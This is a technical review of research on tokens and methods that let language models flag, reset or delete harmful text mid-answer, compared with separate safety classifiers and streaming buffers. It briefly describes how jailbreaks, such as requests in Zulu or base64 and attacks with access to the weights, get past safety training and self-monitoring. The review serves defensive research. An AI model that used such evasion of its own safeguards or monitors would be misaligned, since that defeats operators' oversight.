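The simplest response to a flag is to filter the answer, which needs nothing more from the model. A later revision of the red flag paper keeps filtering and adds a second use, in which the token triggers reflective reasoning about whether the answer is safe. Reflection could let through a harmless answer that the model flagged by mistake, whereas a filter would block it.

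Filtering and reflection place conflicting demands on training. The after-flag term used for filtering keeps the model writing as though the flag weren't there, but reflection requires the flag to change what comes next, so the term can't apply in the same form. The utility and dialogue results above come from versions of the paper up to July 2025, which test the flag only as a detector. A model that learned to reflect after a flag might do better or worse on the same tests.

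Some papers have tested reflection without a special token. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), a language model reads a finished answer and decides whether it is harmful. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, this method flagged nearly all harmful text and reduced the success rate of several kinds of attack to nearly zero. More recently, *Any-Depth Alignment* tested a reflection prompt on Gemma 2 9B. After 500 tokens of a harmful opening, the prompt produced refusals in 95.0% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the test set. But it also raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest from 14.0% to 20.6%. The prompt was ineffective on reasoning models, which need to write at length before they reach a good judgment.

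A red flag token would limit reflection to answers the model has flagged, so most harmless conversations should avoid both the delay and the extra refusals. The reflection could still reach the wrong verdict, because the same model has just written the harmful text, and an attack that led it to comply may also lead it to approve what it wrote.

### A mark at the end of the answer

*Self-Guard* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, current version 2024) trains a model in two stages to end every response with a tag that labels it harmful or harmless, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. They object that Wang and colleagues tested it only on fixed jailbreak prompts, which are ready-made texts for getting around safety training, and not on attacks that adapt to the model.

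The end is in one respect the best place for a judgment, because the model can use the whole answer. *LLM Self Defense* reports that models identify harmful text better when asked about harm after the text than before it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the network. The internal values for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt but became easier to separate as the answer grew, provided that the researchers measured them at an inserted chat-template token.

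When the tag comes at the end of an answer, the operator has to hold back the entire answer until it arrives, or the user will see any harmful text before the software can act. An answer cut off by a length limit never gets a tag. The operator could treat a missing tag as a warning, but this would also block long harmless answers that were cut off. The red flag token avoids both problems because the software can read its probability at every step, but its early judgments are based on less text. An operator could also combine the two, using the flag to stop an answer early and the tag to catch what the flag missed.

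### Marks in pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Marking harmful text at this stage can shape how the model represents it from the beginning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores the raw text for safety and inserts copies of a special token at random positions in each unsafe segment, equal in number to 5% of the segment's length in tokens. Safe text never contains the token, so it marks only unsafe content.

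During generation, the operator can monitor or penalize the token. *Safety Pretraining* does this with Safe Beam Search, a version of beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most promising. Safe Beam Search avoids partial answers after which the model is likely to produce the harmfulness token. The operator can use the red flag token to detect that an answer has gone wrong, while Safe Beam Search uses a similar signal to choose among answers before the user sees any of them. Extending several candidates takes more computation than extending one.

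A forum post, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, describes a similar but cruder scheme. Every sentence or line of code in the pretraining data sits between tags that label it good or bad. At inference, the software starts the answer inside a span tagged good and sets to zero the probability of any tag that would end that span or open a bad one.

Banning the bad tag doesn't change the relative odds of the other tokens. If the tag had probability $p_b$, the software divides the probability of every other token by $1-p_b$. The ban therefore prevents harmful text only to the extent that the model has learned never to write such text outside a stretch marked as bad. If labelling errors left harmful sentences among the good ones, the model can write harmful text even when the bad tag is improbable. Searching over several answers also depends on the labels, but it can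 abandon wording that makes the tag likely. Banning a red flag token would make things worse, because it would remove the warning without changing the text.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead uses a mark to let a model learn hazardous material while keeping it out of the model's default behaviour. Its method, Token Inoculation, is meant for fields such as biology, where hazardous and harmless questions overlap and a model taught only to refuse hazardous questions will also refuse similar harmless ones. The method adapts inoculation prompting, in which training examples of an unwanted behaviour include an instruction asking for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is absent.

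The marking works sentence by sentence on a collection of biology texts that researchers use in experiments on removing hazardous knowledge. An embedding model turns each sentence $s$ into a vector $e(s)$. Two keyword lists, one for manipulation and one for clinical language, pick out two groups of sentences with average vectors $\mu_{\text{man}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clin}}$. The hazard score is the cosine similarity between the sentence and the difference of these averages:

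$$h(s) = \cos\big(e(s),\ \mu_{\text{man}} - \mu_{\text{clin}}\big)$$

The special token is inserted directly before each sentence that scores above a threshold. Further pretraining is unchanged, except that the loss excludes the positions that hold the token. The model learns what kind of text follows the token but isn't trained to produce it. Later fine-tuning gives the token its effect on behaviour. The token is therefore a switch for the operator, closer to the control codes of Keskar and colleagues than to a red flag token, which is useful only because the model predicts it. It would also have to be privileged, since a user who could type it might access material that the method keeps out of ordinary answers.

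How well this works depends on the threshold. *Mark, Don't Erase* warns that a threshold that is too broad marks harmless material, so that refusals spread to it, and one that is too narrow leaves hazardous sentences unmarked. The keyword lists could also give a low score to a dangerous sentence in clinical language. Fine-tuning on a small set of complete harmful answers, as with the red flag token, avoids scoring every sentence but covers far less text.

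### Whether a separate classifier would do

An operator can use a separate classifier to check whether an answer is harmful, and many already do. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the red flag token needs no second model and adds no computation at inference, since the network already produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. This advantage matters more for smaller models. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, has 12 billion parameters, so checking text with it takes roughly four times as much arithmetic per token as running a model with 3 billion. For a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them active, it would add about 3%.

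Some separate classifiers can flag an answer only after the model has completed it, when the user may already have read the harmful part. Zhang and colleagues attribute this delay to separate classifiers in general, but others judge text as it streams. An operator can also run a full-answer classifier on successive portions of the answer, though this takes more computation.

A classifier has practical advantages over the red flag token. One classifier can serve several models, and its developers can update it when a new kind of misuse appears without changing the models. The token requires fine-tuning and some adjustment of settings for each model, and anyone who changes the model later has to check that the token still works.

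The more important difference is that the flag comes from the same network as the answer, so whatever misleads the network about a request may suppress both the refusal and the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attackers with access to the weights could break the link between harmful text and the token, although the trained models still did better than the originals. With a separate classifier, the attacker has to write a prompt that makes the model comply and give an answer that the classifier accepts. This is harder, especially if the attacker can't query the classifier directly.

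A separate classifier can still be unreliable. Both methods learn from labelled examples, and if their developers used similar data, both may overlook the same harms. Zhang and colleagues gave two classifiers harmful requests, each followed by the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Llama Guard 4 blocked 91.0% to 94.9% of them, depending on the test set, and IBM's Granite Guardian blocked 95.6% to 99.6%. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 13.2% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 6.7% of the programming tasks in HumanEval. An operator who blocked everything it flagged would lose many good answers.

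Xhonneux and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues as evidence that classifiers alone are often insufficient, but that work is about harmful fine-tuning data that gets past moderation, which is a different task from checking answers. More importantly, their own experiments compare the red flag token with the original models, with CAT and with a flag fixed at the first position, but not with a separate classifier. They present the token as an additional layer and warn against relying on it alone, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. An operator could sensibly use the token, which takes no extra computation to read, to choose which answers an expensive classifier should examine. This would save money, but any harm that the token missed would never reach the classifier, so the operator would still want to send it a random sample of unflagged answers.

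### Whether existing tokens suffice

*Any-Depth Alignment* presents two defenses that use the assistant header, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Neither needs a new token or changes the model's weights. In the one called Rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the answer so far. It inserts the assistant header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues with the original text.

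Rethinking restores refusal in models with strong safety training. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time with this method, even after 500 tokens of a harmful opening. Most of the well-trained open models also exceeded 95%. The method was weaker on less aligned models, such as a DeepSeek reasoning model. This is expected because the header can only restore refusal behavior that the model already has.

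The other version replaces the 20 extra tokens with the simple classifier, or probe, that reads the network's internal values at the header. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. It stopped nearly all harmful answers in every model they tested, including the DeepSeek model, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Any special token from the header, or just the word that names the assistant's role, gave a much clearer signal than a line break.

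The network computes the red flag token's probability at the last ordinary token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that in unmodified models, harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart at that position as the answer grew. Fine-tuning can make the information that distinguishes them available there, and the dialogue experiments suggest that it does so near the start of an answer. A header token gives access to this information without changing the model.

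The objection is therefore strong for an operator whose model already refuses direct harmful requests. Existing tokens have produced strong results on more models than the red flag token has, and much deeper into an answer. But the harmful openings in these tests came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and a model might reject another model's text more easily than its own. Neither team tested the other's method, so nobody has compared the two on the same attacks.

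The red flag token still has the advantage of giving a reading at every token without extra computation. A check every 100 tokens can let up to 99 harmful tokens through unless the software delays the text. Rethinking also adds up to 200 generated tokens (20%) to a 1,000-token answer, though the probe needs only a brief pass over the header. More frequent checks would let fewer harmful tokens through but require more computation.

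The red flag token might also have an advantage in models with little safety training, because a model learns to produce it from labelled harmful answers and doesn't need an existing tendency to refuse. This is a conjecture, since Xhonneux and colleagues tested only models that already had safety training. The probe's success on the DeepSeek model also makes the conjecture less convincing.

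## Reset tokens that discard the answer so far

A red flag token signals harm and leaves the operator's software to decide what to do. A reset token tells the software to discard what the model has written so far, and the model then writes a replacement. Zhang, Chi and colleagues, who worked at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, developed the reset token method and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They note that safety data can't cover every way of asking for something harmful. Other researchers had got past GPT-4's safety training just by writing requests in Zulu or in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for a model to recognise harm in text it has begun to write than to avoid writing such text in the first place.

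### Building the training examples

Each safety example has a request $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Human preference datasets often include both answers. Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the unsafe one, but Zhang and colleagues use its opening. They cut $y^-$ at random points until Llama Guard 2, an earlier safety classifier from Meta, labels the text before the cut as unsafe. A very short opening might show no sign of harm, while the full answer would teach the model to reset only after it had written all the harmful text. The search stops at the first unsafe opening it finds, which may not be the shortest, so some examples probably teach the model to reset well after the harm begins.

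In the paper's illustration, a user wants to bring cocaine to work and asks where to hide it. The unsafe opening is "Maybe try hiding", and the example continues with the reset token and a refusal. With $u$ for the unsafe opening, the fine-tuning loss for one example is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to emit the reset token and then a safe answer when its text so far is harmful. Because of loss masking, the opening $u$ serves only as context. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer, which trains the model to answer safely from the start.

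The DPO stage uses the two kinds of preference pair described earlier, one in favour of useful resets and one against needless ones. Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $s$ is a random opening of the safe answer:

$$\text{recovery pair:}\quad (u,\ \text{reset},\ y^+) \;\succ\; y^-$$

$$\text{false-alarm pair:}\quad y^+ \;\succ\; (s,\ \text{reset},\ y^-)$$

The shared opening cancels out of the loss, so the pairs train the model only on how to continue after an opening and don't directly reward a safe one. Ordinary DPO on the same data would reward a safe opening, because it would train the model to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$.

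The false-alarm pair is also a weaker lesson than it looks. With $\Delta$ for the change in log-probability since the start of DPO, and $s'$ for the rest of the safe answer after $s$, the gap that the loss depends on is

$$\Delta(s' \mid x, s) \;-\; \Delta(\text{reset} \mid x, s) \;-\; \Delta(y^- \mid x, s, \text{reset})$$

Only the middle term concerns the decision to reset. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues tried, and the loss starts at 0.69. Cutting the reset token's probability from 10% to 0.001% lowers the loss to about 0.34. If the model instead keeps resetting as often but makes each of 50 tokens in the unsafe answer 2.7 times less likely, the loss falls below 0.01. The model can thus reach a low loss on this pair while still resetting needlessly, as long as it writes something safe afterward. Zhang and colleagues mention another possible pair, in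 which an uninterrupted safe answer is preferred to a reset followed by a different safe answer. This pair would target needless resets more directly, but they left it out for simplicity.

### Results on ordinary harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions had already had heavy safety training on private data. For general helpfulness, they used 12,260 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The safety data came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. They used Llama Guard 2 to filter out about 90% of it, leaving the 1,367 pairs in which the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe. An early trial with equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data made the models much less helpful and hardly any safer.

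The baseline models were trained on the same data in the same two stages, but without the reset token. The safety test used 1,033 undisguised harmful prompts from four public sets. Each model gave its most likely answer, and Llama Guard 2 classified that answer as harmful or not. MT-Bench measured helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10, using multi-turn conversations in areas such as writing and mathematics.

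| Model and training | Harmful answers, baseline | Harmful answers, reset token | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, reset token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 5.05 | 4.88 |
| Gemma, SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 | 4.96 |
| Llama, SFT only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 6.67 | 6.82 |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 | 7.12 |

After both stages, the reset token cut harmful answers from about 112 to 63 for Gemma and from 54 to 15 for Llama. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. About 34 of the 49 harmful answers that Gemma avoided were on one test set, StrongREJECT. On the small SimpleSafetyTests set, Gemma did slightly worse with the reset token than the baseline did, with 8 harmful answers out of 100 compared with 5. Llama improved on all four sets.

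In the baseline rows, ordinary DPO left both models about as safe as SFT had, so the extra training stage alone doesn't explain the gain. But 1,367 safety pairs are few by the standards of commercial training, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a reset token would add to a model that already refuses nearly all direct requests.

The evaluation may also favour the method, because Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe openings that taught the model when to reset and graded the test. A model that learned to match the classifier's labels would score well even where people disagree with them. The baseline models got some of this benefit too, because the classifier filtered their data, but they never trained on the openings it had flagged. A second judge or a sample of human labels would have shown how much this matters.

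The abstract and the results table give different starting figures for Llama. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report a fall from 6.1% to 1.5%, and they kept this figure in the version published at ICLR. The results table in both versions gives a starting point of 5.2% or 5.3%, depending on the baseline. The 6.1% was probably taken from the wrong row, since it is Gemma's score with the reset token. The correct reduction is about 3.5-fold, not fourfold as the abstract claims.

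### Knowing how to reset and knowing when

SFT alone reduced harmful answers only slightly, by about 17 for Gemma and 5 for Llama. The models rarely used the reset token after SFT. Gemma reset on 2.4% of the test prompts and Llama on 0.2%, compared with 60.6% and 49.9% after DPO.

Most answers were safe and needed no reset, so a low reset rate isn't a fault in itself. But even if every reset after SFT had prevented a harmful answer, resets would have prevented only about a fifth of Gemma's harmful answers and 4% of Llama's.

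The models had nevertheless learned to use the token. When an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the same SFT-only models reset 56.7% of the time (Gemma) and 66.7% of the time (Llama), though they rarely reset after openings they had written themselves. One possible reason is that every unsafe opening in the fine-tuning data came from another source. The models may have learned to reset when the text doesn't resemble their own writing, a cue that would be missing when they write a harmful answer unaided. This explanation is untested. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) describes a similar split in mathematics, where models respond to uncertainty tokens that researchers insert but fail to monitor their own work as they write.

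DPO used openings from the same data, so unfamiliar text can't be the full explanation. DPO adds a direct comparison between resetting and continuing the harmful answer. The loss keeps falling as the reset becomes more likely relative to the harmful continuation, and the calculation above suggests that the false-alarm pair does little to discourage resets. This would explain both the much higher reset rates and the many needless resets.

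Many of the resets must be needless. Gemma's baseline gave harmful answers to 10.8% of the prompts, and Llama's to 5.2%. If the reset models began their answers about as safely as the baselines, more than 80% of Gemma's resets and about 90% of Llama's interrupted an answer that would have been safe anyway. That assumption is uncertain, since the DPO pairs don't directly reward a safe opening. But in one published transcript, Llama refuses a request for a tutorial on fake news, resets, and then refuses again. In another, Llama writes a message full of sexual threats from a film director to an actor and never resets.

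Both models almost never reset on harmless tasks. So the token separates harmful requests from everyday ones, but it seems to respond to the request at least as much as to the text the model has written. In this respect it resembles a late refusal token. To learn when a reset is needed, a model would have to train on harmful requests that it has already begun to answer safely, and be penalized for resetting, no matter what it writes next.

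### What a reset cannot undo

After a reset, the unsafe text $u$ stays in the model's input along with the prompt $x$, so the model draws its new answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x, u, \text{reset})$. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way for the model to "undo" unsafe text, but a true undo would return to $p(y \mid x)$ and would often fail. Decoding in the main test always picks the most likely token, so the same input gives the same output, and the model would write the harmful opening and reset again without end. The reset works because the new answer depends on both the opening and the reset token that marks it as rejected.

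Zhang and colleagues trained for only one reset per answer, which let them use standard SFT and DPO. Cundy and Ermon treat writing with their backspace token as a Markov decision process in which an action can lead back to an earlier state, and standard preference training doesn't obviously fit that framework. With one reset, the harmful opening, the reset token and the new answer form a single string, whose probability is easy to compute. This argument for a single reset isn't quite complete, because a transcript with two resets would also be a single string as long as the deleted text stays in the input.

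Their second reason is that answers after a reset were almost always safe, so a second reset would seldom have been useful. The published rates support this for Llama. Even if all its remaining harmful answers had followed a reset, only 3% of its resets would have ended in harmful text. For Gemma, the same calculation gives up to 10%, so a second reset might have helped more often. Models rarely reset more than once, and when they did, the software returned the text after the last reset.

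A reset cannot take back output that has already left the system. An operator who streams answers can hold back the latest 50 or 100 tokens, but a reset can come at any point, so only holding back the whole answer gives full protection. This matters more because the model is not trained toward safe openings. A model that relies on resetting may begin to comply more often than one that has learned to refuse at once.

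The problem is worse for an agent, a model that can use tools to act. If the agent sends an email and then resets, the software can delete its reasoning and the command, but the recipient still has the email. All 1,033 test prompts asked only for text, so the published results don't cover such cases. An operator could have the software check the reset token's probability before each action and stop if it is high. This would use the reset token as a harm-marking token and would help only if the model recognised the danger before acting.

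In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the paper that introduced BSAFE, Sel and colleagues also call it wasteful to discard pages of text because of one toxic sentence.

### Correcting course in plain language

A model can change direction without a special token by generating a statement, partway through an answer, that it won't continue. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Course-Correction*, noticed that Llama2-Chat sometimes did this unprompted and built a test for it. They took 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, gave each model the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens. GPT-4o judged how many of these changed course. The score is the average over values of $k$ from 10 to 80 in steps of 10.

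The ten models they tested differed widely. Llama-3-Instruct 8B corrected itself 96.3% of the time, Llama2-Chat 7B 61.6%, and Vicuna 7B, which had no specific safety training, 15.1%. Size did not predict the rate, since the 7B version of Qwen2 scored 85.5% and the 72B version 18.2%. Longer harmful openings made correction harder for some models, but with Llama2-Chat and Vicuna the rate first fell and then rose as the opening got longer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer opening may give the model more evidence that something is wrong, which fits the hypothesis behind the reset token. They also note that some models tend to add a warning after giving the harmful content, when a correction is of little use.

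To train the skill, Xu and colleagues started from 50,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They cut each answer at four places, roughly a fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through, and added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide". Llama2-Chat then completed the correction. Together with a fully safe answer and the uncorrected harmful one, this gave six responses per request, ranked

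$$\text{safe} \succ \text{corrected at } \tfrac{1}{5} \succ \text{at } \tfrac{2}{5} \succ \text{at } \tfrac{3}{5} \succ \text{at } \tfrac{4}{5} \succ \text{uncorrected}$$

Six responses form 15 pairs, so the full dataset has 750,000 pairs for DPO. Five of each 15 compare the fully safe answer with a response that begins harmfully, which rewards a safe opening. The other ten compare responses that share a harmful opening, which rewards an earlier correction. Neither of the reset token's pairs rewards a safe opening, but its developers could add one that does.

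Training raised Llama2-Chat's score from 61.6% to 83.5%. Qwen2 7B, which was already good at correcting itself, gained only 1.4 points. Both models also became somewhat harder to jailbreak. Xu and colleagues report that general performance fell by less than 1%. That is true of most of their benchmarks, but Qwen2's MT-Bench score fell from 8.41 to 7.95, while Llama2-Chat's rose from 6.27 to 6.93. The reset models' MT-Bench scores also moved in both directions, by up to 0.44 points, so small changes on this benchmark are poor evidence of harm or benefit in either study.

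The drawback of plain-language correction is that it leaves the earlier text in the answer. In one sample output, the trained Qwen2 model is asked for a death threat, agrees to help, starts a sentence of advice and then breaks off with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Here the user sees only a clumsy reply, but if a model corrected itself two fifths of the way through a recipe for a poison, the user would already have that much of the recipe. A reset token could remove that text, provided that the operator hadn't yet shown it.

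A correction in plain words, unlike a reset token, needs no privileged token or special software, and it shows the user that the model has changed course. It also works when somebody runs the model on their own machine, although that person can remove the behaviour by further training. Xu and colleagues varied the correcting phrase at random so that the model wouldn't depend on a single phrase that could be exploited. A reset token is a single signal by design, so software can detect it easily, but an attacker also has only one token to suppress.

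### Recovery training after the reset token

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* describes masked SFT, often followed by DPO, as the typical way to train reset tokens, so the original method still seems to be standard. Much of the newer work on recovery studies reasoning models and does not use a reset token. These models write a long chain of thought before the final answer. If the operator hides that reasoning, the model can abandon a harmful plan there and still give a clean answer, without software to delete text.

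Chi and Smith, who also worked on the reset paper, took part in one such project, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The researchers started some of the model's reasoning for it, using harmful reasoning for harmful requests and overcautious reasoning for harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if it overcame the bad start. Compared with the same kind of reinforcement learning without bad starts, average scores rose by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and by 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The second gain is more interesting for reset tokens because none of the reset examples begins with an unnecessary refusal and recovers into a helpful answer, so the model has only learned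 to use the token to move toward caution.

The bad starts in that work still came from other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that such fixed examples can't keep up with a model's errors as they change during training. Despite its name, their method uses no reset token. During training, a classifier checks the model's reasoning token by token. When it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores what came before. The model later continues from this stored text and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. The store has a limited size and drops its oldest entries, so the examples stay close to the model's current mistakes.

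On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this did not help with direct harmful requests. The model answered safely 85.1% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 86.1% for plain reinforcement learning and 86.9% for the method of Peng and colleagues. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harmful request, it reached 91.3%, compared with 70.5% and 74.9% respectively. With a Llama model, the advantage over Peng and colleagues' method was much smaller (94.6% to 93.0%). Training on a model's own errors therefore seems to help most with requests unlike those in the training data, and how much it helps depends on the model. The SFT-only reset models seem to have been held back by the same gap between fine-tuning and actual use, so training a reset token on the model's own harmful openings is an obvious experiment.

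In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the software decides when the model should check its text. While the model writes, the software inserts a question about whether the text so far is harmful. If the model judges that it is, the software goes back and has the model write a safer version. This method needs no training or new token, and even a model that would never reset on its own has to judge its text. That judgment can be wrong, as with the reflection prompts described earlier.

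## Tokens that remove only the harmful part

A reset makes sense when the model should have refused the request, because then nothing in the answer is worth keeping. It works badly when a long, useful answer contains one harmful sentence. Sel and colleagues at Google and Virginia Tech give the example of a model that writes pages of good code and adds one offensive comment. The user asked for nothing harmful, so a refusal would be wrong, and a reset would make the model rewrite every page.

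The second attempt can also contain something harmful. Suppose an answer has 30 sentences and each has an independent 2% chance of being harmful. The chance of a clean answer is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. After a reset, the model has a 45% chance of writing something harmful again, and Zhang and colleagues trained their models for only one reset. Partial backtracking keeps the harmless sentences, so the model repeats the risk only for the sentence it rewrites.

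### A copy that marks what to cut

In BSAFE, short for backtracking for safety, the model marks harmful text by repeating it. Sel and colleagues' data-generation prompt includes an example answer about how a good leader operates. The answer is sound except for a sentence partway through, "He is smart and confident", which they class as minor sexism. After writing that sentence, a BSAFE model would emit the backtrack token, repeat the sentence, emit the replace token, write "They are smart and confident" and continue. The software removes both copies of the faulty sentence and both tokens, so the user sees only the replacement.

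With $x$ for the request, $k$ for the text to keep, $h$ for the harmful stretch, $s$ for its safe replacement and $c$ for the rest of the answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BSAFE}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{backtrack},\, h,\, \text{replace},\, s,\, c \mid x, k, h)$$

As in reset training, the first $h$ is only context. (The published formula leaves $h$ out of the context, but the explanation beside it makes sense only if the model has something to correct.) The loss covers the copy, the replacement and the rest of the answer, so the model learns to write like the text in $c$ as well as to correct itself, which affects the quality of its ordinary answers.

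The software uses the copy as a search string to find the passage, so the model doesn't have to specify its position or length. Language models are good at repeating recent text, but if the copy differs from the original by a word, an exact search fails and the operator needs a fallback, such as withholding the answer. If the copied phrase also appears earlier in the answer, the software could cut the wrong occurrence unless it always cuts the latest one.

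Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, such as one for toxicity and another for bias. The operator can then turn off or adjust one kind of correction without changing the others. Sel and colleagues mention a medical researcher for whom a ban on medical information would be too strict.

### Where the 128,000 examples came from

Sel and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 27B to generate 128,000 question-answer pairs. The prompt specified a topic, a kind of violation, the number of harmful sentences and whether they were minor or major. Gemma then wrote an innocent-looking question and an answer that started normally, turned harmful and then corrected itself. The harmful sentences could come anywhere in an answer, and some answers had several.

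They set the temperature to 1.5 for variety. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable. For three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 0, raising it from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of the least likely token from 0.6% to 2.7%. Over a whole answer, this produces more variety but also more odd word choices.

The examples in the prompt were also unpolished. In an answer about Lunar New Year, the supposedly corrected sentence begins "Meanwhile, in the Philippines may incorporate a mix", which isn't grammatical. Gemma had to imitate such examples, and the BSAFE models then learned from what Gemma wrote.

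A model trained only on these pairs might learn to expect a mistake in every answer. Sel and colleagues therefore added everyday instructions from Alpaca and the training problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. Gemma 2 27B also wrote the answers to these.

### A number instead of a copy

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF), five of the six BSAFE researchers and one new colleague replaced the copy with a count of tokens to delete. They presented the method at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and posted the paper more widely in February 2026. When the model has written something harmful, it emits a token naming the category of violation, then a token giving the number of preceding tokens to delete. It then writes the safe version and continues.

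The operator's software, here called the output handler, keeps the latest part of the answer in a small buffer before passing it on. When it reads the command, it deletes the stated number of tokens from the end of the buffer and doesn't show the command. It doesn't change the model's internal state, so the harmful text and the command both remain in the model's input, as the discarded text does after a reset.

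The handler could roll that state back. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. *IterGen* (2024), a system for generating text with a required structure, crops this cache whenever it goes back, so the network continues as though the deleted text had never existed. Rolling back takes little computation. Cundy and Ermon show that adding a token and deleting some number of the latest tokens are the only actions that don't require recomputing earlier steps.

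A complete rollback of the model's state could lead it to repeat the same mistake. But if the state is left alone, the harmful text stays in the input for the rest of the answer, and language models tend to continue as they began. Training therefore has to teach the model that a deletion command cancels what came before it.

Leaving the state alone also means the model's transcript no longer matches the visible answer. Suppose the model deletes 12 tokens, writes 5 new ones, and then has to remove those 5 and the 3 visible tokens before them. That deletes 8 tokens from the visible answer, but the same point is 22 tokens back in the transcript, because the 12 deleted tokens and the two command tokens are still there. The training data and the handler have to count the same way, or the second deletion will cut in the wrong place.

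A small mistake matters more when the model counts tokens than when it copies them. If each word of "He is smart and confident" is one token and the full stop another, the model has to give six to delete the sentence. If it gives five, a stray "He" is left in front of the replacement, and if it gives seven, the last token of the previous sentence is also removed. *IterGen* avoids this problem by having a program do the counting. The program goes back a number of grammatical units and works out the token position, but something outside the model has to decide when to go back.

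The count also runs backwards from the model's current position, so a model that detects a 12-token violation 20 tokens after it ends has to delete 32 tokens and generate the 20 harmless ones again.

### What one correction costs

Suppose a model would generate a 600-token answer if it made no mistakes, but it produces a 12-token violation after the first 500 tokens. Assume that it detects the violation immediately and that the safe replacement is also 12 tokens long.

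After a reset, the model writes a complete new answer, so the first 500 tokens, the 12-token violation and the reset token are wasted, for a total of 513. A BSAFE model wastes the violation, its 12-token copy and two control tokens, for a total of 26. An RLBF model wastes the violation and two control tokens, for a total of 14.

More generally, for a violation of $n$ tokens that starts after $m$ good ones, the extra tokens are

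$$\text{reset: } m+n+1 \qquad \text{BSAFE: } 2n+2 \qquad \text{RLBF: } n+2$$

The overhead of a reset depends mostly on how late the violation comes, while that of the other two depends only on the violation's length. The table also includes a longer violation, of 79 tokens, in the same place.

| Method | Extra tokens, 12-token violation | Total generated | Extra tokens, 79-token violation | Total generated |
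|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset and full new answer | 513 | 1,113 | 580 | 1,180 |
| BSAFE | 26 | 626 | 160 | 760 |
| RLBF | 14 | 614 | 81 | 681 |

If the model refused after the reset, it would generate far fewer tokens, but the user would lose the useful answer.

The RLBF experiments suggest that a typical violation is close in length to the longer one. When the researchers rewrote RLBF's corrections in BSAFE's format, using the number saved an average of 79.1 tokens per corrected answer. By the formulas above, the saving is $n$, the length of the deleted text, so if each answer had one correction, the average deletion was about 79 tokens, or several sentences.

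The shorter command saved an average of 72.6 tokens compared with BSAFE's own corrections. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* estimates that savings of this size amount to roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models and 5 to 10 seconds on small devices. The estimate for hosted models implies a speed of 20 to 30 tokens per second. A faster service, running at 100 tokens per second, would save less than a second, so it would benefit less than a phone would.

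### How much text to hold back

An operator who streams answers to the user needs a buffer at least as long as the longest deletion. With a buffer of $B$ tokens, the handler shows each token only after the model has written $B$ more, so a deletion of up to $B$ tokens removes only text that the user hasn't seen. If a deletion is longer, the handler can still correct the final text, but the user may already have read some of the deleted text.

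The buffer delays the first word by $B/v$ seconds, where $v$ is the model's speed in tokens per second. Holding back 100 tokens delays every answer, including the great majority that need no correction, by four seconds at 25 tokens per second and by one second at 100 tokens per second. Since the average deletion seems to be about 79 tokens, a buffer of 20 or 30 would often be too short. An operator could set a maximum deletion length and withhold the whole answer when the model signals a longer deletion.

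Operators who use a separate safety checker face the same choice. NVIDIA's *output rail streaming*, part of its guardrail software documentation, describes checking text in chunks, for example 200 tokens at a time with 50 carried over for context. By default, the user receives each chunk before the check, which is faster but means the user has already seen any text that fails. The other setting checks each chunk first, so the user has to wait. Either way, a violation ends the stream with an error, and the user loses the rest of the answer.

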